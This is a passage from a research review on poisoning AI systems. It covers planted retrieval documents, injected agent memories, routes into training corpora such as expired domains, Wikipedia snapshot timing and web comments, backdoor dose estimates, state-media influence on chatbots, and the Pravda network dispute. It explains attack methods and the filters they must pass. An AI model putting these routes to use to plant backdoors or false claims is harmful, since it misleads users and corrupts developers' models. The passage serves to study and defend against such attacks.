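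PoisonedRAG is a partial exception, since the correct answers to its questions were often in the collection. The false texts displaced them because the search ranked texts only by how well they matched the question, and five false texts filled every place in the results. A company that runs a simple search over its own files could be exposed in the same way, even on well-documented subjects. On the open web, the risk is greatest for narrow questions, such as those about a new supplement or a small local firm, and people often ask such questions.

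### Planting something in an agent's memory

Some assistants and agents keep notes on past conversations or tasks and search them when a new request arrives. This works like searching web pages, except that the agent tends to treat its own notes as experience. *AgentPoison* (2024), by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, tested what happens when an attacker can add a small number of records to those notes. The agent retrieved the planted records when a request contained a trigger, and rarely otherwise. This gave the agent a backdoor without any change to the model's weights. The team demonstrated the attack on agents for driving, answering questions and handling hospital records.

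*AgentPoison* assumed that the attacker could write to the agent's memory directly. Shen Dong and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*. Their attacker was an ordinary user who could only send requests, and the agent itself wrote the misleading records that later affected other users. The attack needs a memory that several users share, so it would not work on an assistant that keeps each person's notes separate.

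Outside text can also alter what a model stores about a user. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Google's Gemini save false information about a user. Google rated the risk as low because the attack only worked if the user took part, and Gemini displays a notice when its memory changes. Some companies have since tried to plant recommendations this way.

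A planted page can have a lasting effect if the assistant has memory. Without memory, a page about kettles might cause one bad answer, and the next search might return a better page. But if the assistant saves a note that the user prefers the Tarnbeck kettle, the note can affect every later conversation about kitchens, even after the page is gone. Deleting the note fixes this, but someone has to notice it first, and the assistant may have written other notes based on it.

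### Planted documents compared with poisoned training data

| | Poisoned training data | Planted document |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 250 documents for triggered gibberish, about 500,000 for Hu and colleagues' strongest planted command, plus getting them into the corpus | One page where nothing else answers the question, five texts per question in PoisonedRAG |
| Speed | Usually months, until a developer trains and releases a model | About a day in Germain's test |
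| Reach | All users of a model trained on the text, even without search | Any model whose search returns the page, but only on matching questions |
| Visibility | The answer gives no source | The answer often links to the page |
| Repair | Further training or a new training run | Remove the page, block it or rank it lower, and delete any stored notes |

Planting a document is a cheaper and faster way to spread one false claim than poisoning training data. Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on their entire study, including questioning three chatbots. One page can also affect several companies' products at once, as Germain's did, whereas poisoned training data affects only models trained on it. But the work grows with the number of questions. PoisonedRAG used 500 texts to cover 100 questions, while a model that learned a general bias in training could show it on questions the attacker never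 thought of.

Planted pages are also easier to investigate, because anybody who follows the link can read the page and report it. But people seldom follow these links, according to Germain, and five of the answers in Guerra and colleagues' test used planted material without citing it. Removing a page also leaves any copies on other sites in place.

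## Measurements of whether outsiders' text reaches training data

A planted page can work as soon as a search tool finds it, but poisoned text reaches training data only if a crawler collects it and it passes the developer's filters. The training experiments skipped these steps. Fewer studies have tested whether an outsider could get text through them.

### Expired links and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that hundreds of papers had simply assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and found a way to do it in large image datasets. Because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, the maintainers of these datasets often publish a list of captioned web links instead of the images. Users download the images from those links, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names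 have expired, and whoever buys one controls what its links return. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of 408 million.

To see whether anyone still used the old lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and answered every request for an image with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for domains that had new owners and now returned different images. They found no sign of an attack, though they examined only a sample of a few thousand domains in the larger dataset.

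Developers train language models on periodic copies of Wikipedia. Editors often reverse vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the site is copied stays in that copy permanently. The copying followed a published schedule and a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They used past edits and the time editors took to reverse bad ones to estimate that well-timed edits could have reached the copied version of 6.5% of English articles. The estimate ignores blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing, which the researchers expect would keep a real attacker below that figure.

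Even 6.5% of Wikipedia would be a tiny part of a modern corpus. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf and colleagues), Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public corpus, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the corpus. That would still be many articles, and for a backdoor, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the corpus.

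Reviewers objected that the attack on links worked only where datasets lacked ordinary integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. Six of the ten datasets have since published checksums, which let a downloader detect a changed image, but three datasets released after the paper first appeared had none.

The Wikimedia Foundation also cut its copies of Wikipedia from two a month to one in January 2026 and began replacing the system that makes them, according to its *Publish Dumps 2* (2026). The old system still produces the widely used file of current articles. The foundation did not mention poisoning, and apparently made the changes for other reasons. Fewer copies give an attacker fewer chances, but don't by themselves make the timing of those chances harder to predict. Developers can also protect themselves by waiting before they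 use doubtful edits. *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a score from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial arm, that estimates how likely editors are to reverse each edit.

Common Crawl is harder to protect. Carlini and colleagues note that it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to remove false text. A page may also change completely for legitimate reasons.

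### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues looked for a route into this much larger body of text. Many sites let visitors comment, so strangers can add text to pages they don't own. The researchers estimated how often such a comment would get from a crawled page into a finished corpus.

They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the archived copies, they replaced the existing comments with their own text, a question and answer averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the plain text, removing menus and other boilerplate, and applied the filters that Dolma 3's makers used. The table shows what happens to a million crawled pages at each step.

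| Step | Share that remains | Pages left out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| The page passes the test for English | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

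The last three steps together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the overall estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead of 0.13%, without explaining the difference. Graf and colleagues point out that either figure is larger than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every crawled page that has comments.

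The researchers did not post on real sites, because that could have harmed the people who run and use them. Instead, they set up their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, and could post there under the default settings. A real site may have a spam filter, a moderator or a login page that blocks such comments. In a separate, larger count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, about 23%, let people post without an account. The 3.4% estimate also counts pages that require one. All the sampled pages were already in the archive, so the estimate doesn't account for the chance that no crawler returns after somebody comments.

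Like comments, advertisements let an outsider put text on somebody else's page, but that text never reached the corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl does not do. None of the other slots contained a text advertisement. They then visited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run the code. Most of the advertisements loaded, but inside frames whose contents the surrounding page can't access. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, all of it fragments of code or links that Google had generated to fill an empty space.

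### From 0.13% to 190,000 pages

Graf and colleagues combined their estimate with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a gibberish backdoor:

pages to try = 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than the total suggests. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could handle even a million pages. But the calculation combines two experiments that used very different text, and it can't predict what a real attacker would need.

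The documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of random tokens that any reader would notice. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens and reads like ordinary English. 250 such comments would add about 12,500 tokens of poison to the corpus, compared with 420,000 in the backdoor experiment, and each would sit in a page of unrelated text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such small pieces can plant a backdoor.

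Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted several types in pages that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them. False claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of 300 pages. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of 257 pages. Another type of poison was meant to make a model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. Its harmful content survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%, and the poison can't create the intended backdoor without the trigger.

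Rewriting therefore keeps the kind of poison to which the number 250 doesn't apply. Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on such claims. Even their smallest dose was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments, and its effect mostly faded in fine-tuning.

The next table shows how far the answer moves when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Chance per page tried | Texts needed in the corpus | Pages to try |
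|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original calculation | 0.13% | 250 | 190,000 |
| Only pages that need no account | 0.03% | 250 | 850,000 |
| Comments must match the backdoor experiment in tokens | 0.13% | 8,400 | 6.5 million |
| Comments must match the smallest dose in the 1.3-billion-weight model | 0.13% | 10,400 | 8 million |
| The poison is gibberish and the developer rewrites every page | 0.0016% | 250 | 16 million |

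Several of these obstacles could apply at once. The last row also rests on an assumption that favors the attacker, that gibberish gets through the earlier filters as easily as fluent comments do. Even success at this stage would not complete an attack, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate one from beginning to end.

### Planted text that is already in Common Crawl

Some outsiders' text has reached Common Crawl outside of any simulation. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI have released. Two are "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. The team found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page was also in FineWeb, a public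 pretraining corpus.

These 564 documents are a poor match for a backdoor, even though they number more than twice 250, because the tools aim to waste crawlers' time or spread errors, not to tie one behaviour to a trigger. The count covers only addresses that somebody made public, so the archive may well hold more. Many of the documents may be newer than the crawls behind FineWeb, so one page in 564 shouldn't be treated as a survival rate.

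*Anti-AI in the Wild* covers people who put text on their own sites, which is easier than getting it onto someone else's. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) covers a wider range of sites and reports 9,676 pages in Common Crawl with instructions aimed at AI systems. Among pages for which older copies existed, 93% already contained such instructions three months earlier, and 65% a year earlier. Such text was rarer on the most popular sites. The instructions target models that read a page while answering, but crawlers collect them too. The 93% and 65% figures exclude pages that site owners had already cleaned up, so planted text in general may not last as long.

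DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) checked Common Crawl for a network of pro-Kremlin sites and found that propaganda gets into the archive too. DFRLab also reports signs that language models have taken in this material. The tarpit page entered a finished corpus, but a text's presence in the archive alone doesn't show that it did the same.

### Curation as an accidental defence

Developers filter web text mainly to get better models, but filtering can also give considerable protection against poisoning. The Dolma 3 filters discarded about 95% of the pages that carried Graf and colleagues' comments. They also discarded about 93% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, and the researchers do not consider the difference significant. The filters score a whole page, so a few dozen words near the bottom do little to change the score. This may also be why rewording the comments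 in response to the filters' results did not significantly help them get through.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code documents they examined from Poison Fountain. They then ran Poison Fountain's code through the public filters used for StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. They check things like format and structure, which can be fine even when the code is bad.

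So curation works best against text that looks strange, such as gibberish, and much less well against fluent, false text. A filter that counts symbols would be unlikely to stop a company from spreading the false claim about its kettle.

Some filtering steps could be stricter than those in Graf and colleagues' test, which removed duplicates only when whole documents matched. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Dolma 3 developers reduced 252.6 billion web documents to a usable size, including a later step that removes passages repeated across the corpus. That step might remove a comment pasted word for word onto thousands of pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a developer's account of another model, describes scoring every document for factual accuracy, grammar and other qualities, and keeping only those with high overall scores. This might catch a page full of false claims, but it would be less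 likely to catch one false comment under an accurate article.

### Leading laboratories, smaller languages and open corpora

It is unclear how these measurements apply to the most capable models. The leading companies run their own crawlers and don't publish full lists of the pages they collect or their rules for discarding them. Their crawlers may visit different sites or return more often, and their software may remove all comments. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate comes from one public set of filters and could differ with others.

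Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that by July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. If carefully run sites are more likely to do this, a larger share of the pages crawlers can still reach may come from sites that strangers can easily edit. But a developer that pays publishers for text instead would depend less on such pages.

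Models for languages with fewer web pages may be more exposed, because a campaign of a given size makes up a larger share of the text. That should help an attacker who wants to shift opinions. The larger share would help much less with a backdoor if success depends on the number of poisoned documents. Developers of these models also have less text to choose from. *KORMo* (2025), for instance, describes a Korean model whose developers combined three public web corpora with pages they had collected themselves.

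Carlini and colleagues repeated their estimate for Wikipedia in 35 other languages and found that 22 editions were easier to poison than the English one. The share of articles that an attacker could have reached ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between copies, which made it easier to predict when the copying would reach an article. Wikipedia is also a larger part of the training data in many of these languages. The earlier warning about blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing applies to these estimates too. Graf and colleagues' figure of 0.13% can't be extended to these languages, because their filters remove pages that aren't in English.

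Open corpora carry a different risk because their makers publish the sources and often the filtering tools, so an attacker can find out in advance whether a page is likely to get through. Graf and colleagues gained little when they tried to exploit this, but they tested only short comments and one set of filters. Openness also helps defenders. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could find the tarpit page in FineWeb because anyone can search that corpus, but outsiders cannot search a company's private corpus for it.

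## Audits of deployed chatbots for the effects of propaganda

Outsiders can put questions to a company's chatbot even when its training data is private. Auditors have often looked for the effects of propaganda, because governments publish a great deal of it, usually free to read and easy to crawl. The most detailed evidence concerns Chinese state media, and the main dispute is about Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites.

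### Chinese state media in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used six studies to trace government text from the web to chatbots' answers. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Chinese central government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for this "state-coordinated" text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl.

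To find copies, they compared runs of five consecutive words. If run i appears aᵢ times in one document and bᵢ times in another, then

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √(Σ aᵢ²) × √(Σ bᵢ²) )

They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two documents of equal length, with no repeated runs, reach that score when they share a fifth of their runs, which is unlikely unless one copied the other or both copied a third document. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

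The team tested whether five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated media. Given the first ten words of 20-word phrases, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The phrases were therefore probably in the models' training data, though perhaps in copies from other sites.

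Neither result shows that the text affected any answers. To test whether it did, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, one on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar subjects and dates, and one on random Chinese web text containing neither. After giving each copy the same English post-training, they asked it about China in Chinese and measured how often its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. A copy as favourable as the original would score 50%. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy scored almost 80%.

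This experiment provides the work's causal evidence, because the copies differed only in the text the team added. All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the government, so part of the effect came from Chinese writing in general, but scripted news had the largest effect. The score counts how often answers moved in the government's favour, not how far, though some moved a long way. For example, the original model called China an autocracy, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. But the team trained each copy on a concentrated block of one kind of text, whereas a commercial developer mixes state media with far more text of other kinds. Waight and colleagues say they can't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

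The effect was strongest for questions asked in Chinese, which suggested testing commercial models by asking them the same question in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about China, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On prompts about other subjects, they chose it about half the time. With a language model as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap also appeared with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

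Because the team chose the language of each prompt, these tests show that the language changes the answer, but they don't show that propaganda is the reason. Chinese writers with no link to the state may also write more favorably about their government than people writing in English do, censors remove critical text, and a developer's post-training may work differently in the two languages.

The last study is purely correlational and covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers about its government tended to be in that language compared with English. The pattern held when the team used Chinese or Spanish as the comparison instead. But countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much independent writing exists online in their languages.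 Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six results has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media fits them best as a group. Their argument is fairly convincing for China, where they found the text in a corpus, phrases from it in commercial models and an effect in a controlled experiment. For the other countries, it depends on the correlation and the analogy with China.

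### The same tests on newer models

The team ran its audits in 2023 and 2024. Messing, a team member, later repeated the main ones on current models, and every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, so a straight line would account for about 79% of the variation between countries (0.89²). This is a very strong association, but it is not evidence of cause.

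The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases. Their completion rates for these phrases were still at or above those for ordinary Chinese web text, so the rise may mostly mean that newer models memorise more of everything.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss the influence of propaganda, because a model that gives the official view in every language could show no gap. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both Chinese and English, and the most favourable of nine models in each. Because the Chinese government regulates DeepSeek, the company's own post-training could explain those answers as easily as state media on the web.

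### How much state media each language contains

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured state media in far more languages. They extracted 118 million articles from two public pretraining corpora, FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart FineWeb-2, by searching for the web addresses of known state outlets. Their definition of state media includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded whether the state controls each outlet. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

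| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The list of government-controlled outlets includes the US-funded Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe, so the Uyghur and Belarusian figures don't necessarily measure text from the Chinese or Belarusian governments.

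State media supply only 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese ones, because those languages have so much other text. Waight and colleagues' Chinese figure is higher, at 1.64%, but they counted copied wording on any site, while Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. About 12% of Waight and colleagues' matches came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%, so the two figures may well be consistent, though the corpora and lists of outlets differ. If they are, counting by web address could miss most of the state's text in other languages too.

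Li and colleagues report that controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Li and colleagues attribute the steep rise in the first share after 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers, which cut the number of pages from independent outlets much more than from controlled ones. Their percentages use the 2025 labels for every year, and in 2025 the US government's foreign broadcasters moved from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rises from 33% to 82%.

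These are measurements of exposure. Li and colleagues did not train models on the corpora to see what the state media in them does.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

In February 2024, a French government agency exposed the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls the tactic of planting text for language models "LLM grooming". People use the term for both data poisoning, where the text is meant for training data, and planted documents, where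 it is meant for search results.

Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that only 5% of chatbots' answers supported disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site. The table compares their audit with NewsGuard's. The details of NewsGuard's audit come from the AI Incident Database.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in an "innocent", a "leading" and a "malign" way | 13: five from NewsGuard, five on obscure claims in Pravda stories, three on widely debunked claims |
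| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450, one for each prompt and chatbot | 416, eight for each prompt and chatbot |
| Supported the false claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Did not support it | 217 debunked it, 82 gave no real answer | 395, of which 30 cited a Pravda site |

Alyukov and colleagues' choice of claims explains only part of the difference. The three widely debunked claims were easy, but even if all 21 supporting answers came from the other ten prompts, the rate for those ten would be 6.6%. If all 21 came from the five prompts borrowed from NewsGuard, the rate for those five would be 13%, still well under half of NewsGuard's figure. The wording probably contributed, since a third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated users with bad intentions. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots, which may have been worse. Developers also had time to make changes, because Alyukov and colleagues ran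 their test on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's widely reported findings.

Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's totals have a separate category for debunked claims, but NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts nor its rules for sorting answers, so outsiders can't check how it treated borderline cases.

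The lower figure isn't very precise either. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time they received the same prompt, so the 416 answers contain little more information than 52 would, with one per prompt and chatbot. Google's Gemini produced 14 of the 21 failures, supporting the false claim in 13.5% of its answers. A different choice of four chatbots could easily have halved or doubled the overall rate.

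### Data voids as a rival explanation

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations of Pravda sites to data voids, the gaps in reliable coverage that Guerra and colleagues used for their invented claims. If a user asks about an obscure allegation that only Pravda sites have covered, a search returns their pages. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts. All 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or to the five prompts on obscure claims, and none came in answers about widely debunked claims. Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support the false claim.

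This is good evidence about search but much weaker evidence about training, because a model could repeat a claim it learned from its training data without citing anything. In the audit, nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, while most of the answers that supported disinformation came from Gemini. Data voids explain Copilot's links well but don't obviously explain Gemini's mistakes, which might have come from training, other sites or a tendency to agree with the question.

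Both explanations can be true, since anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids, intentionally or not. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target voids, but think that if Pravda were doing so, it would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas its sites copy and translate pro-Kremlin material on everything.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows how badly chatbots can do when every question comes from a void. GDI, which analyses online disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. But Claude presented it as true in only 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, so the share of all answers that stated the claim as fact was

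0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20% for Claude, and 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34% for Mistral

A summary of this audit could therefore give a headline figure for Claude of either 70% or 20%. Asking a question only once can also mislead. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a certain village. In some answers it found no evidence of this, in some it attributed the claim to Russia, with or without a caution, and in others it stated the capture as fact.

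### What larger audits have found

A much larger test supports the lower estimates for ordinary use. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) criticised earlier auditors for using few questions, not explaining how they chose them and ignoring random variation in the answers. They built a program that writes questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. In December 2026, they reported in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* on almost 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 questions, about three from each model per question.

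Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about the Kremlin's own narratives agreed with them, and the rate was lower for questions based on news. When a model presented the Kremlin's view, it questioned that view more than half the time. No model did best on every measure. Gemini cited no Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. NewsGuard's own later work is consistent with these findings. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR in which chatbots mostly debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

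The results are less reassuring for narrower material. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them.

Audits that count propaganda sources instead of false claims can produce high figures even when the chatbots say nothing untrue. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that the major chatbots cited propaganda most of the time when asked about international conflicts. Such a count would include an answer that quotes a Russian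 state agency to explain Russia's position and then contradicts it. The citations may still matter to European regulators, because the EU has banned some of these outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes an investigation by Reporters Without Borders, which found that most chatbots give users access to the banned outlets' content.

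Counting false claims has the opposite weakness, because it misses answers that are slanted but contain no false statement. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) compares how models write about the war in Ukraine and finds consistent leanings in framing and place names, even in models that look neutral on tests of factual accuracy. This helps reconcile Greene and Shapiro's low rates with the large effects found by Waight and colleagues, who asked which of two answers was kinder to a government. A chatbot could give the kinder answer every time without repeating a false claim.

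### From an archive to a model

Most of these audits start with chatbots' answers. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, instead started by searching Common Crawl for propaganda, then tested whether a model had memorised it. It found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it.

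DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained Meta model, the opening of known articles to see how it would continue them. The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine and appeared in Common Crawl at least 17 times. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from one of the sites used by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.

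DFRLab concludes from this that training data "has already been compromised". The evidence supports only the narrower claim that at least one model memorised one RT article and a few press releases linked to a Chinese influence network. The test could not cover the Pravda network, because the model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer.

Pages in the archive still have to pass a developer's filters, and Pravda's pages don't always pass. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the whole network by its web addresses, along with other outlets under EU sanctions, though they believe nobody had filtered propaganda this way before. A filter may have stopped Doppelgänger's pages too. But DFRLab's negative result doesn't prove that Meta left those pages out, because a model can learn from text without memorising it word for word.

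A model can memorise an article without repeating its claims as true. A pretrained model given the opening of an RT story continues it as RT would, but the chatbot built from it may still call the story false. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model, but Souly and colleagues were testing a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, and the number doesn't carry over to opinions about a heavily reported war.

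DFRLab is right that smaller developers who use public crawls with little filtering are at greater risk. They can easily filter out the web addresses of known propaganda sites, but this could miss text copied to other sites, and Waight and colleagues' 12% figure is a rough indication of how much. DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia's contributors had cited Pravda sites as sources, which gives propaganda another way around the filter.

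### Telling training from search, and intent from volume

Links are an unreliable guide to whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it by searching. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without giving citations, so GDI had to compare the text of the answers with possible sources. Dates can settle some cases. Mistral's answers about the captured village concerned events from the summer of 2026, so it is much more likely to have found the claims by searching than to have learned them in training.

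Auditors can also change what the search returns and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues did this with questions about 251 disputed territories. In 8 of 16 settings, answers were less accurate when the model retrieved state media than when it did not search, and in 2 they were more accurate, judged against Wikipedia. So state media can sway an answer through search alone. GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, which reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the model may already have leaned towards them, and 34 answers are too few to tell. A clearer test would repeat each question with search switched off. To confirm that training was responsible, auditors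 would also need to know what the developer trained on, and ISD says that limited access to data makes it impossible to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

Auditors can infer even less about intent from a chatbot's answers. Waight and colleagues compare the influence of state media to data poisoning, but they think this influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and most of the articles would exist even without language models.

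Some evidence that Pravda was intended to influence chatbots comes from sources other than the chatbots' answers. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that someone in those circles had the idea, but not that the network's operators built it for that purpose. DFRLab points out that the English-language Pravda site gives crawlers a complete directory of its pages, though ordinary publishers also do this to help search engines find their articles. Alyukov and colleagues add that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, so even an operator's claim to have poisoned a chatbot would not be reliable evidence.

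## Case reports of poisoning outside the laboratory

Propagandists, activists, bloggers and security researchers have all said they poisoned AI systems, and security companies have caught others trying. A case can establish that somebody made an attempt, that their text or file got into a dataset or working system, that it changed how a model behaves, or that it did harm. Most recorded cases establish only the first one or two of these.

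| Case | Attempt | Got into a dataset or system | Changed a model's behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Racist public posts |
| Anti-AI activists' faulty text and code (2026) | Yes | Yes, Common Crawl | Not shown | Not shown |
| Companies' instructions for assistants' memories (2026) | Yes, by 31 companies | Yes, in links sent by email | Varied by assistant, no counts | Not shown |
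| Malware in model and data files | Yes | Yes | No, it attacks the computer | Yes, a break-in at Hugging Face |
| A backdoored dataset on Hugging Face (2026) | One blogger's claim | One blogger's claim | Not shown | Not shown |
| Jailbreak text and DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Unclear | Plausible | Claimed, without a control test | Not shown |

The chatbot Tay is the only case with a clear effect on a model's own behaviour. Users got it to produce racist abuse and Holocaust denial. Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7 attributes this to poisoned data, and told the technology news site The Stack that Tay was a precedent. But Tay learned from its conversations with the public, and the result was immediately visible. Developers of current models usually collect their text months before release, so Tay is a poor guide to the risk of a hidden backdoor.

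### Activists and artists

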